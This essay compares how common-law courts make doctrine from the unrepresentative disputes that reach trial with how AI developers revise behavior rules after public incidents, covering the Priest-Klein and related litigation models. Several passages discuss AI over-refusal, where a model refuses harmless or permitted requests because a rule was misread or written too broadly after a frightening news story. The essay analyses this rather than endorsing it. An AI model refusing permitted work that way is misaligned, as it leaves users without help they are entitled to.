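# Common-law case selection as an analogy for revising AI behavior rules after public incidents

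## How disputes make law and how incidents change AI rules

Common law is law that judges make while deciding disputes between particular people. It began in England and spread to countries that Britain once ruled, including the United States, where much of the law on contracts, accidents and property still comes from court decisions. Judges cannot seek out disputes, so they make this law from the ones that people bring to court and fail to settle. These are a small part of all the disputes that the resulting rules will govern.

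Companies that develop AI models also write general rules for how their models should act, and they often revise those rules after a failure becomes public. For example, a newspaper may report a chatbot's dangerous answer, or a family may sue. When the company changes its instructions, the change applies to every later conversation, including many that have nothing in common with the one that prompted it. Legal scholars have argued for well over a century about how unusual cases affect the rules that courts draw from them. Their theories and evidence may help explain what happens at AI companies, if the two ways of making rules are similar enough.

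### From a dispute to a precedent

Most disputes end long before they reach a judge. Someone suffers a loss, blames somebody else, and either drops the matter or asks for compensation. If the other side refuses, the injured person (the plaintiff) may file a claim against them (the defendant). The two can settle at any point after that, in which case the defendant pays an agreed sum, the plaintiff gives up the claim, and no judge rules on who was right. If they don't settle, the case may go to trial, where a judge or jury decides what happened and applies the existing law to it. A losing party who thinks the judge got the law wrong can appeal. Appeal courts mostly accept the trial court's findings of fact, decide the legal question, and publish their reasons.

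*MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* reached New York's highest court, which decided it in 1916. Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when the defective wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it. But MacPherson had bought the car from a dealer, and under the older law a buyer with no direct contract with the manufacturer could usually sue it for negligence only over inherently dangerous products, such as poisons. A jury found for MacPherson, and Buick appealed. The court held that a negligent manufacturer could owe compensation even without a contract and even for an ordinary product. MacPherson received his compensation, and the new rule applied to every other manufacturer in New York.

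In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, the legal theorist Schauer treats the decision as a clear example of judges making law, alongside *Donoghue v Stevenson*, in which the House of Lords reached almost the same result for Britain in 1932. May Donoghue said she had drunk ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposed snail in it. The Lords ruled on the legal question before any trial, and the parties later settled, so no court established whether there had been a snail.

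Both decisions became precedents. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025), an essay on law and AI, borrows an old dictionary definition of a precedent as an earlier case that people may take as an example or a rule for later ones. A precedent has force because later courts must follow it, or at least give it weight, even when they disagree with it. Lower courts follow higher ones, and a court also gives weight to its own past decisions, though it can sometimes overturn them. When the US Supreme Court overturned its abortion precedents in 2022, it called adherence to precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command". Doctrine consists of the general rules that courts state when deciding cases and apply to later ones.

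A court in *MacPherson*'s position therefore decides both who wins on these facts and, at least provisionally, how a whole class of future cases should come out. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought it a merit of the common law that it "decides the case first and determines the ...". Many nineteenth-century judges would have denied doing the second, because they believed they were finding rules already present in the law, a view few lawyers hold now.

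A court can hardly avoid the second job, because it says something general whenever it gives a reason for its decision. If Buick must pay because a careful manufacturer would have inspected the wheel, the same reason applies to every manufacturer that could have inspected a part and did not. Schauer makes this point, and to show that lawyers take such reasons seriously, he notes that they filed 222 briefs in the US Supreme Court in the last three months of 2004 and that every one quoted an earlier decision of that court. Stated rules vary in how tightly they bind. In *Miranda v. Arizona* the Supreme Court supplied nearly the exact words that police must use to warn a suspect, whereas other decisions announce only a broad standard. Schauer's argument covers both kinds of rule, as long as they constrain later cases to some degree.

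American federal courts may make constitutional rules only when deciding a genuine dispute. Defenders of this restriction, and of the common law generally, argue that a genuine dispute shows the judge how a rule works in practice. Schauer replies that it shows how the rule works in one instance, which the judge may mistake for a typical one.

### What AI behavior rules are

Behavior rules are a developer's written instructions on how its AI should act. Some developers publish theirs. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has had a public Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written "constitution". Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct in September 2026. According to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026), the code should guide the company's model development from 2027.

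OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the fullest view of such rules. It separates a small set of hard rules, which neither users nor businesses building on OpenAI's models can override, from a larger set of defaults, which they can. A request for help making a bomb falls under a hard rule. The policy against abuse is only a default, so the model should generally comply when users ask it to mock them. In one of the Spec's worked examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer supplies the plan, and the disapproved one first demands an ethical justification. OpenAI chooses informative examples, often ones close to an important boundary, while courts have no comparable freedom to choose their cases.

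OpenAI does not put every internal policy distinction into the Spec, and it says much of the writing consists of translating existing work on behavior and safety into simpler language. An outsider who compares two published versions will therefore miss some of what changed.

Developers also write system prompts, instructions that the model receives along with a user's messages. In January 2026, OpenAI used one to make its GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational and recorded the change in its *Model Release Notes*. In its *Model Spec* (2025), the company promised further transparency when it uses system prompts to significantly change how its consumer products behave.

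OpenAI employees write nearly all of the Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI credited several improvements in its September 2025 revision to an exercise that gathered views from the public, though the company chose which views to adopt.

A new rule changes a model's behavior only after the developer applies it, through a system prompt or through training. A system prompt takes effect as soon as the developer installs it, but training takes longer. Caputo describes the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three steps. The developer first trains a model on a mass of text to predict what comes next. Human raters then compare pairs of the model's answers against a written policy, and the developer uses their choices to build a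 second model that scores answers. Finally, the developer trains the first model to give answers that score well. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, another AI compares the answers using a list of written principles. The developer can then train a changed principle into the model without instructing human raters again and collecting thousands of new judgments.

Either way, a model can fail to behave as the text says, so a revision to the text is weak evidence that the model has changed. OpenAI usually aims to keep the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' actual behavior, and it acknowledges that training sometimes teaches the wrong thing or fails to carry over to unfamiliar situations. When it reorganized the Spec around five values in October 2026 and dropped most of the style rules, it said that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version, as Constantin (2026) reported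 in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

Revisions also happen without a scandal. OpenAI names four usual sources of change, but does not give the share of each: public issues and feedback, problems that staff find in development and testing, changes in higher-level policy, and new capabilities or products. The September 2025 revision, for instance, added principles for agents (models that take actions on a user's behalf) after OpenAI had released one. Microsoft, however, tied the timing of its draft code partly to recent hacking campaigns that used AI agents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026).

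### The analogy, step by step

The comparison pairs each stage of the legal process with a stage in the life of an AI failure.

| In the courts | At an AI developer | What the pair shares |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute | AI failure, or alleged failure | One event among the many that a general rule could cover |
| Settlement | Private fix | The matter can end without a new public rule |
| Trial | Publicity | The event comes into the open and calls for a response |
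| Court | Developer | Someone responds to the event and also writes the rule for later ones |
| Doctrine | Behavior rules | General instructions govern events that nobody has yet seen |

OpenAI's handling of its o4-mini model in June 2025 resembles a legal settlement. The company deployed a new version to improve the length of the model's answers, then withdrew it less than a week later because its automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. OpenAI posted two lines about the withdrawal and announced no new behavior rule with it. The fix was private in that the company's own monitoring prompted it, but the notice was public, much as a settled lawsuit may leave a filing in the court records.

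A public incident is an AI failure, or alleged failure, that becomes widely known through news, social media, a lawsuit or an official inquiry. It only loosely resembles a trial. A trial tests the facts, at least in principle, while a developer may have to respond to a news story before anyone has checked them. The parties to a lawsuit also control whether it reaches trial, since either can refuse to settle, but a developer may have no control over whether a user posts a screenshot.

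Comparing the developer to a court needs the most care. A judge is supposed to have no stake in the outcome, but the developer is usually the party that people blame, so it resembles a defendant who also writes the law. A developer can also change its rules without an incident or leave them unchanged after a bad one, whereas a court must decide the cases properly before it.

Schauer, though, gives a reason to think that the legal argument could apply more strongly to developers than to courts. In his basic model, one event prompts one rule. He admits that this is artificial for the common law, where judges keep adjusting doctrine as cases come in. He thinks the model is more realistic for families, private associations and often administrative agencies, where a single event does lead someone to make a rule. An AI company that amends its instructions after one notorious conversation is making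 a rule in the same way.

OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution that cannot anticipate every case and so needs interpretation, clarification and explicit rulings. It also argues that published rules constrain change because any change must be explicit.

### Caputo's analogy: the model as judge

The best-developed comparison between law and AI training, by Caputo, instead likens the AI model to a judge. A judge decides a new case by finding patterns in past decisions and extending them. A model similarly answers a new prompt by extending patterns from its training data, and Caputo calls the answer "a kind of holding". When precedent allows more than one result, judges turn to considerations such as justice or policy. Developers use training to give models principles that serve a similar purpose, so that a model does not supply a recipe for anthrax merely because it is the most likely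 continuation of the text. Caputo uses this similarity to suggest how theories of legal interpretation could improve training, including methods that teach a model from decided examples.

That is a theory of how a decision-maker applies rules and past examples to something new. The selection of incidents matters earlier, when someone decides what the rules will be. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) separates the problem of specifying how AI systems should act from the technical problem of making them comply. The developer specifies how the system should act, and in that role resembles a court making law. The model, on this view, is more like an official who applies the law case by case. Its answer to one user does not ordinarily bind its answer to the next, as a precedent would, unless the developer trains on that answer or writes a rule because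 of it.

The two analogies are compatible, but they help explain different faults. Caputo's comparison is the useful one when a model refuses a harmless question because it has misread a sound rule. If the model refuses because the developer wrote the rule too broadly after a frightening news story, it has applied the rule correctly, and the fault is in the lawmaking.

### Three questions for the evidence

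Whether faults of that second kind are common depends first on which cases or incidents reach the rule-maker. These make up the case stream, and a selection effect is a systematic difference between them and all the cases the rule will govern. Legal scholars have closely studied selection effects in courts, especially through the Priest-Klein model of which disputes go to trial. With AI, a dangerous answer may make a better news story than an over-refusal, which is a refusal of a request that the AI should have fulfilled. If so, developers will hear more about dangerous answers than about over-refusals.

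An unusual case need not produce a bad rule, however, so it also matters whether the cases that arrive distort the rule. A representative case resembles most of the cases the rule governs in the respects that matter to the rule, and it can be unusual in every other respect without distorting the rule. MacPherson's wheel was made of wood, but the new doctrine did not depend on that. Lawyers have long said that hard cases make bad law. Testing this saying would require measuring rule distortion, the gap between the rule adopted because of a particular case and the rule that would best serve all governed cases.

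A court can narrow or overturn a poor precedent only when someone brings a suitable case, and the pressures that made the first case unusual may also affect which cases follow, so later cases may not correct the error. An AI developer can rewrite a bad rule without waiting for another incident, as long as someone notices the rule is bad.

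## Formal models of which disputes reach trial

A trial costs both sides money, so a plaintiff and a defendant who expect the same result can usually both gain by settling. If both are sure that a court would award $100,000, the defendant will pay about that much to avoid a trial, and the plaintiff will accept it. A dispute reaches trial only when something prevents this bargain. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that whether the bargain fails depends on the facts of the dispute, so judges see a biased sample of all disputes. The sample would be fair if bargains failed by chance, for example because one side happened to hire a quarrelsome lawyer.

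Their article is the 47th most cited legal article, according to Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025). Many readers remember it only for predicting that plaintiffs will tend to win half of all trials. Klerman and Lee think its lasting contribution is the broader claim that tried cases differ systematically from settled ones. That is also the claim that matters for lawmaking, because court-made rules govern both kinds of cases.

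### Disputes on a line of facts

The model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law requires. Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, give the example of a traffic accident, where the line is the car's speed. The speed limit of 30 miles per hour is the decision standard, the point that separates cases the plaintiff wins from cases the defendant wins, so the driver must compensate the victim only if the car was going faster. In the original model the court always finds the true speed, so the plaintiff's real chance of winning is either 0 or 100 percent.

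The two sides are less well informed. The driver remembers a glance at the speedometer, the victim saw the car coming, and both can talk to witnesses and look at the physical evidence. Each side estimates the true speed, y, with some error. The plaintiff's estimate is yp = y + εp and the defendant's is yd = y + εd. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero, with a standard deviation of σ. If σ is 5 miles per hour, about two-thirds of estimates fall within 5 miles per hour of the true speed.

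Both sides know L, the decision standard. *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman 2016) adds that the parties' errors can include mistakes about the law as well as the facts. This makes the model more useful for studying precedent, since a case that produces new doctrine usually begins with some doubt about what the law is.

Each side also knows that its own estimate may be wrong, so it works out a probability that the plaintiff will win:

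Pp = Φ((yp − L)/σ) for the plaintiff, and Pd = Φ((yd − L)/σ) for the defendant.

The function Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its center. A victim who estimates the speed at 30 therefore puts the chance of winning at 50 percent. An estimate of 35, one standard deviation higher, raises that to 84 percent, and an estimate of 25 lowers it to 16 percent.

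Nearly all later models start with a probability of winning instead of a line of facts. Klerman and Lee suggest that Priest and Klein did not do this because errors in estimating a probability can push it past 100 percent. If a plaintiff's true chance were 98 percent and estimates could err by ten points in either direction, some plaintiffs would believe they had a 108 percent chance. A line of speeds avoids this problem because it has no end point.

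### The condition for a trial

The rest of the model comes from work by William Landes, Richard Posner and J.P. Gould in the early 1970s. *AI and the law* (2024) explains their reasoning with the example of a man who blames a careless car dealer for his losses. He will accept any settlement worth at least what he expects from a trial, which is the damages multiplied by his chance of winning, minus his trial costs. The dealer will pay up to the damages she expects to owe plus her trial costs. If his minimum is below her maximum, both will accept any sum in between.

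Priest and Klein also count the cost of reaching a settlement. The plaintiff's minimum is then PpJ − Cp + Sp, and the defendant's maximum is PdJ + Cd − Sd. The dispute goes to trial when the minimum exceeds the maximum, which simplifies to:

Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Pp | The plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win | Depends on yp |
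| Pd | The defendant's estimate of the same chance | Depends on yd |
| J | Damages that the defendant pays if the plaintiff wins | $100,000 |
| Cp, Cd | Each side's cost of going to trial | $15,000 each |
| C | Cp + Cd | $30,000 |
| Sp, Sd | Each side's cost of settling | $5,000 each |
| S | Sp + Sd | $10,000 |

Both probabilities are estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win, so the left side is the plaintiff's estimate minus the defendant's. The right side is the extra cost of a trial as a share of the damages. With these values it is 0.20, so a dispute goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate is more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's.

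Klerman and Lee compare two disputes in which the sides disagree about the facts by the same amount. In the first, the plaintiff's estimate is exactly on the decision standard and the defendant's is one standard deviation below it (30 and 25 miles per hour in the traffic example). The plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50 percent, and the defendant puts it at 16 percent. The 34-point gap is above the threshold. The plaintiff will take no less than $40,000 and the defendant will pay no more than about $26,000, so the dispute goes to trial.

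In the other dispute, both estimates are two standard deviations lower: the victim estimates 20 miles per hour and the driver 15. The victim puts the victim's chance of winning at about 2 percent, and the driver puts it at about 0.1 percent. Their estimates are still 5 miles per hour apart, but their probabilities differ by only about 2 points, so they settle for a small sum or nothing. They also settle when both estimates are far above the limit. If the driver estimates 40 and the victim 45, both think the victim is almost certain to win, and any payment between about $90,000 and $108,000 is better for both than a trial.

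The difference arises because the bell curve is thick in the middle and thin at the ends. A few miles per hour change who is likely to win near the speed limit but change almost nothing far from it.

A close dispute goes to trial only if the plaintiff is more optimistic than the defendant by a wide enough margin. In the model, with a threshold of 0.20, disputes go to trial 32 percent of the time when the true speed is exactly 30 miles per hour, about 9 percent at 40, and about 1 percent at 45.

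These numbers depend on the threshold. Priest and Klein used one-third in their simulations, which would reduce the 32 percent to 22. They based that threshold on the share of the award that American plaintiffs' lawyers commonly charge. Klerman and Lee object that a lawyer on a simple one-third fee takes the same share of a settlement, so the fee does not measure the extra cost of a trial. The fee also leaves out the defendant's costs.

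Two of the model's other assumptions are more doubtful. The model assumes that the two sides always settle if some sum would satisfy both, but real negotiators can miss such a settlement by holding out for better terms. It also assumes that the sides never tell each other what they believe about the facts. Critics object that if they did, they might come to agree and settle every dispute. Lee and Klerman reply that it is unclear how negotiation could get both sides to report their beliefs truthfully, since a victim who privately thinks the car was going 28 has little reason to say so.

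### Five hypotheses and their proofs

Priest and Klein supported their conclusions with graphs and simulations, so for three decades it was unclear exactly what they had claimed and whether it followed from the model. Klerman and Lee separate those claims into five hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Claim |
|---|---|
| Trial selection | Disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. |
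| Fifty-percent limit | As both sides' estimates become more accurate, the share of trials that plaintiffs win approaches 50 percent. |
| Fifty-percent bias | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial is closer to 50 percent than it would be if every dispute went to trial. |
| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of the trials. |
| No inferences | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial reveals nothing about the legal standard, the judges or the quality of claims. |

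In 2016 Lee and Klerman proved the trial selection, fifty-percent limit and asymmetric stakes hypotheses. They kept the assumption that the two sides settle whenever both would gain, and also assumed that the distribution of disputes along the line is continuous, strictly positive and bounded. In the traffic example, this means that accidents happen at every speed, and that their frequency has no sudden jumps and has an upper limit. The results hold whether or not the two sides know how common accidents are at each speed.

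The proof of the fifty-percent limit begins with symmetry. A dispute 3 mph above the 30 mph speed limit is as likely to go to trial as one 3 mph below it. If accidents were equally common at all speeds, plaintiffs would therefore win half of the trials, however accurate the estimates were. Accidents are not spread evenly, but as σ shrinks, only disputes very close to 30 mph still go to trial. Any continuous distribution is almost flat within a narrow enough band, so the plaintiffs' win rate approaches one half.

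In symbols, let z be a dispute's distance from the standard in units of σ, let Π(z) be its probability of going to trial, and let g be the distribution of disputes. Plaintiffs' win rate at trial is:

∫₀^∞ Π(z) g(L + σz) dz ÷ ∫₋∞^∞ Π(z) g(L + σz) dz

As σ approaches zero, g(L + σz) approaches the constant g(L), which cancels. Π is symmetric around zero, so half of what remains lies on the plaintiffs' side.

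Suppose that disputes follow a bell curve and the legal standard lies one standard deviation above its center. Plaintiffs would win 16 percent of cases if every dispute went to trial. As both sides' estimates improve, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial rises toward 50 percent, although the law and the accidents stay the same. This limit can't be observed, because two sides with perfect estimates would agree on the outcome and never go to trial. Klerman and Lee think real courts are far from this limit, since actual settlement rates are much lower than Priest and Klein believed.

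The fifty-percent bias hypothesis concerns these ordinary conditions and is only sometimes true. Lee and Klerman proved it for sufficiently accurate estimates, provided that plaintiffs would not win exactly half of all disputes. For estimates of any accuracy, they proved it only in the version where the two sides ignore how common each kind of dispute is. That proof also requires the distribution to be symmetric and "logarithmically concave", a technical condition that, among other things, rules out two separate peaks. Neither requirement is enough alone, but a bell curve satisfies both.

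Stakes are unequal when one side would lose more from an adverse judgment than the other would gain. A manufacturer that loses a product liability case may also lose sales and face more suits. Buick was in this position in *MacPherson*, because a ruling against it would also help later buyers. In a patent suit the plaintiff can have more at stake, since a judgment that the patent is invalid would also bar suits against other infringers.

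If the plaintiff would gain only a fraction α of what the defendant would lose, the trial condition becomes αPp − Pd > (C − S)/J, where J is now the defendant's loss. Suppose that losing the 34-point dispute would cost the defendant $200,000 in all, while the plaintiff would still gain $100,000. The most the defendant will pay to settle rises from about $26,000 to about $42,000, which exceeds the plaintiff's $40,000 minimum, so they settle. A defendant with more to lose than the plaintiff settles doubtful cases and goes to trial in those it expects to win, so it wins most trials.

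The no-inferences hypothesis would be a problem for anyone who tries to learn about the law from trial results. Under it, if a court made the rule more favorable to plaintiffs, both sides would adjust their settlements, disputes near the new line would start going to trial, and plaintiffs would win about as often as before. Klerman and Lee showed in earlier work that the hypothesis is generally false, even in Priest and Klein's own model. The win rate stays constant only at the limit; otherwise, selection reduces the effect of a legal change on the win rate but doesn't remove it.

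### When one side knows more

Priest and Klein assume that both sides are equally well informed, but a surgeon often knows better than her patient whether she made a mistake. Bebchuk (1984), in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, showed how a difference in knowledge can itself prevent a settlement. In his model, the defendant knows the plaintiff's chance of winning. The plaintiff knows only how common each chance is among defendants, and makes one settlement offer, which the defendant can accept or refuse.

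Imagine 30 patients who are each suing a different surgeon for $100,000. Ten of the surgeons know that they have an 80 percent chance of losing, ten know that theirs is 50 percent, and ten know that it is 20 percent. No patient can tell which sort of surgeon she is facing. A trial costs each side $10,000 more than a settlement, as in the traffic example, so the surgeons will pay up to $90,000, $60,000 and $30,000. The patients choose among three demands:

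| Demand | Who settles | Average result per patient | Patients' win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | Surgeons with an 80 percent chance of losing | $46,700 | 35 percent |
| $60,000 | Surgeons with an 80 or 50 percent chance | $43,300 | 20 percent |
| $30,000 | All surgeons | $30,000 | No trials |

The patients do best by demanding $90,000. The surgeons most likely to lose accept, so the patients' ten strongest claims settle and the other 20 go to trial. Patients win 35 percent of those trials, although they would have won half if all 30 had gone to trial. The cases that reach the judge include the surgeons' strongest ones, so they are not simply the closest disputes.

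The pattern reverses if the plaintiff knows more. For example, an employee may know better than her employer how her supervisor treated her. If the employer makes a settlement offer, employees with weak claims accept it and those with strong claims go to trial. *Asymmetric Information and the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Hylton 1993) predicts that plaintiffs will win less than half of trials where defendants have the better information, more than half where plaintiffs do, and exactly half only where neither side has the advantage.

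Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, proved the statement in his title for a simple model of this type. In the surgeon example, suppose half the surgeons have a 95 percent chance of losing at trial and the rest have a 70 percent chance. The patients do best by demanding $105,000, the most that surgeons in the first group will pay. Only the second group goes to trial, and the patients win 70 percent of the time. If the chances are 60 and 15 percent instead, the patients do best by demanding $70,000, and they win 15 percent of the trials. The win rate depends on the mix of surgeons and has no general tendency toward 50 percent.

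Shavell also showed that, for any given win rate at trial, the settled cases could have had any other win rate if they had gone to trial. Gelbach (2016) extended Shavell's main result to Priest and Klein's trial condition by showing that a generalized version of their model can represent Shavell's. The fifty-percent prediction therefore depends on both the trial condition and Priest and Klein's particular assumptions about what each side knows.

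In a related model by Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde, the better-informed side makes the offer. A plaintiff with a weak claim would like to pass it off as strong by demanding a large sum. The defendant discourages this by refusing larger demands more often, so the probability of trial rises steadily with the strength of the claim rather than jumping at a cutoff.

Selection occurs in all these models because the strength of a claim affects both who would win at trial and whether the dispute settles. Surgeons who know they will probably lose negotiate differently from surgeons who know they will probably win, so the two groups cannot go to trial at the same rate. Klerman and Lee know of only one model in which the cases that go to trial resemble the rest.

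Joel Waldfogel's *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* compares the two theories' predictions, which differ most when trials are rare. If disputes go to trial because the plaintiff happens to be more optimistic than the defendant, plaintiffs' win rate should approach 50 percent as trials become rarer. If one side knows more than the other and goes to trial only when it expects to win, the rate should approach 0 or 100 percent.

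Real disputes probably lie somewhere between these extremes. In an employment case, the worker may know more about how her supervisor treated her, while the employer knows more about how her work compared with her colleagues'. Each also knows something about what the other knows better. Klerman and colleagues modeled two sides with imperfect, overlapping information and added explicit rules for bargaining. In most versions of the model, close disputes were still the most likely to go to trial.

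The fifty-percent prediction was much more fragile. If the plaintiff makes a single final offer, she can settle nearly all the cases she would probably lose, along with those she is very likely to win. The remaining cases are fairly close but favor her, so she wins more than half of the trials. When the defendant makes the offer, he wins more than half. A court that saw plaintiffs winning most trials could therefore conclude that the law strongly favored them, even though the cases before it were close.

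### What the models imply for lawmaking

A judge who made doctrine from trials in the Priest-Klein model would know a lot about conduct near the existing legal standard and little about conduct far from it. If accidents were equally common at all speeds, roughly nine in ten trials in the traffic example would involve a true speed between 20 and 40 miles per hour. Fewer than one in a thousand disputes over a driver going 50 would reach trial. The rule from those trials would still govern that driver and determine what the victim could demand in a settlement.

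Courts do decide clear cases, though more often without a trial. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, studied 102,721 American cases and found that courts decided highly predictable ones more often than moderately uncertain ones. They suggest that a defendant who is almost certain to lose may not contest the claim, and that a judge may dismiss a hopeless claim. Such rulings seldom give a court reason to reconsider the law.

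Whether seeing mostly close cases harms doctrine depends on what the court is trying to decide. Someone choosing between speed limits of 30 and 32 miles per hour needs to know about drivers at 31, and close cases are representative for that purpose. They are a poor guide to how many people the rule deters from driving at 50, or to how cheaply most disputes settle under it. A judge who sees only close cases may also conclude that the rule is unclear and needs replacing, even though people use it to settle thousands of disputes that never reach court.

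The model predicts that tried cases will be hard only in the sense that they lie close to the line between winning and losing. It gives no reason to expect trials to involve unusual hardship or great public importance. The model's selection of close cases also depends on two sides bargaining over money, so the result would not carry over to an AI failure that becomes public because a journalist finds it alarming.

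Changing a legal rule changes which disputes reach trial. If a court raised the limit in the example to 40, a dispute about a driver doing 30 would go to trial 9 percent of the time instead of 32 percent. Drivers doing between 30 and 40 would no longer be liable. The court would see fewer disputes than before about the slower of these drivers and more about those doing nearly 40, so most of what it learned about the change would come from cases near the new limit. *Endogenous cases and the evolution of the common law* (Parameswaran 2018) models this feedback for a court trying to discover the best rule. The court's past decisions affect which cases it hears next, which influences whether it writes broad or narrow opinions. The law eventually settles because the court loses its incentive to make controversial rulings, but some uncertainty about the rule remains.

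Unequal information would bias the cases that reach trial toward those the better-informed side is more likely to win. In the example of the 30 surgeons, the judge never sees the ten who were most likely to lose. A judge who took the other 20 as typical would think surgeons more careful than they are, and might make the rule more lenient. Hylton (2005), in *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution*, models a similar drift, in which decisions gradually come to favor the better-informed side even though judges do not try to favor it.

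The models of settlement described so far also assume that the two sides care only about the present dispute. An insurer or a government agency that expects many similar disputes will care about the precedent too. Parameswaran and Samuel (2025), in *The Evolution of the Common Law with Strategic Litigants*, find that plaintiffs who look ahead may settle or abandon claims even when going to court is free, because a ruling could leave them with worse law. Defendants who look ahead may provoke a test case to clarify the law when the plaintiff would ordinarily not have sued.

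## Arguments and models of how one case bends a rule

When lawyers say that hard cases make bad law, they usually mean that a judge may bend a sound rule to spare one person hardship, and many other people then have to live with the result. The close cases in the Priest-Klein model are hard in a different sense, and how much a case can damage a rule depends on which sense applies.

### The saying and its cases

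*Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (Shahshahani, 2021) traces the saying to English courts of the early nineteenth century. In *Hodgens v. Hodgens* (1837), a husband whose wealthy wife had left him said he could not afford to support their children and asked for money from her property. The law did not require a mother to support her children while their father was alive. A court in Dublin ruled for the husband anyway, to save the children from destitution, but the House of Lords reversed the decision. "We have heard that hard cases make bad law," said Lord Wynford. He called the case extremely hard and hoped the wife would feel a moral duty to provide for the children.

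In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an injured coach driver sued the man who had supplied the coach, blaming hidden defects for the accident. The supplier's contract was with somebody else, so the court held that he owed the driver nothing. Baron Rolfe, one of the judges, admitted that this was a hardship for the driver but thought it should not influence the court, because hard cases "are apt to introduce bad law". In both cases the judges mentioned the temptation to bend the rule in order to reject it, so neither decision is an example of a hard case making bad law.

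Justice Holmes widened the saying in 1904, in his dissent in *Northern Securities Co. v. United States*. The US Supreme Court had ruled for President Theodore Roosevelt's administration, which challenged a merger of competing railroads that had created the largest company in the world. Holmes wrote that "great cases, like hard cases, make bad law". He was referring to cases made famous by "some accident of immediate overwhelming interest", whether or not they matter to the future of the law. Such an interest, he wrote, exerts "a kind of hydraulic pressure" that bends even settled principles.

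A case can be hard because it involves a special hardship, meaning a fact that strongly supports a particular result but that the legal rule leaves out, or because the public cares a great deal about who wins. Lawyers also call close cases hard, meaning cases in which, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin put it, "no settled rule dictates a decision either way". In *Hodgens*, the law plainly favored the wife, so the case was not close. Shahshahani checked every reference to the saying in Supreme Court opinions and knows of nobody who has used it to mean that close cases make bad law.

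*Garcia v. Google* is a modern case of special hardship. Cindy Lee Garcia answered a casting call for an action film set in the Arabian desert and appeared in it briefly. The filmmakers dubbed insults to Muhammad over her lines and turned the footage into *Innocence of Muslims*, which set off protests around the world. Garcia received death threats after the trailer appeared on YouTube. She sued to have the trailer taken down, claiming she owned the copyright in her performance.

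She would ordinarily have had little chance, because American courts treat only the people with artistic control over a film as its authors. They do this because a film would be very hard to sell or show if everyone who worked on it had a claim. A panel of a federal appeals court still ruled for her in 2014, but a larger group of judges from the same court reversed that decision in 2015.

The threats were a good reason to help Garcia, but they had no bearing on who had created the film. Shahshahani thinks the panel twisted copyright law for her sake, and suggests that the larger group of judges could resist the pressure because the hardship fell on only one person. But that was also true when the panel ruled in 2014, so it does not explain why the two groups disagreed.

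### A model of the court's choice

Shahshahani's model shows how a court that knows the best rule might still depart from it. Suppose workers sue their employers after accidents. Let x1 measure the employer's precautions and x2 the danger of the job, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with every combination equally likely. Under the best rule, the employer pays whenever its precautions fall short of the danger (x1 < x2).

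But suppose the court cannot include danger in the rule. The legislature may have forbidden it, danger may be too expensive to prove, or the fuller rule may be too complicated for employers to follow. The court can then only choose a cutoff, r, and make employers pay if their precautions fall below it. The share of cases that reach the ideal result is 1/2 + r − r², which is highest, at 75 percent, when r is 1/2.

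The court wants a good rule, but it also wants the right outcome in the case it is deciding. The model uses e for the importance of that outcome to the court. The court's payoff is:

U = −|r − 1/2| + e if the present case comes out right, and U = −|r − 1/2| if it comes out wrong.

Suppose an employer's precautions were 0.6 in a job with a danger of 0.7. The worker should win, but loses if the cutoff is 0.5. To rule for the worker, the court has to raise the cutoff to 0.6, since the model lets it choose either outcome when the precautions exactly equal the cutoff. By making this change, the court loses 0.1 in the quality of the rule and gains e. If e is 0.15, the court is 0.05 better off, so it raises the cutoff. If e is 0.05, the court would be 0.05 worse off, so the cutoff stays at 0.5 and the worker loses.

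More generally, when the right outcome conflicts with the best available rule, the court distorts the rule if:

e > |x1 − 1/2|

Moving the cutoff to 0.6 lowers the share of later cases that come out right from 75 to 74 percent. In effect, the court gives this worker justice at the price of one extra wrong decision in every hundred. The price rises steeply for cases farther from the original cutoff:

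| Employer's precautions (x1) | Chance that the worker should win but would lose | Importance (e) above which the court bends the rule | New cutoff | Later cases that come out right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45 percent | 0.05 | 0.55 | 74.8 percent |
| 0.60 | 40 percent | 0.10 | 0.60 | 74.0 percent |
| 0.75 | 25 percent | 0.25 | 0.75 | 68.8 percent |
| 0.90 | 10 percent | 0.40 | 0.90 | 59.0 percent |

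Shahshahani draws four results from the model. A case without a special hardship never makes bad law, because a rule that covers every relevant fact gives the right outcome without bending. Among cases with a special hardship, important ones are more likely to make bad law, as Holmes believed. Closer cases are also more likely to make bad law, because the right outcome conflicts with the rule more often and a smaller change is enough to reverse the result. But when a closer case bends the rule, it bends it less.

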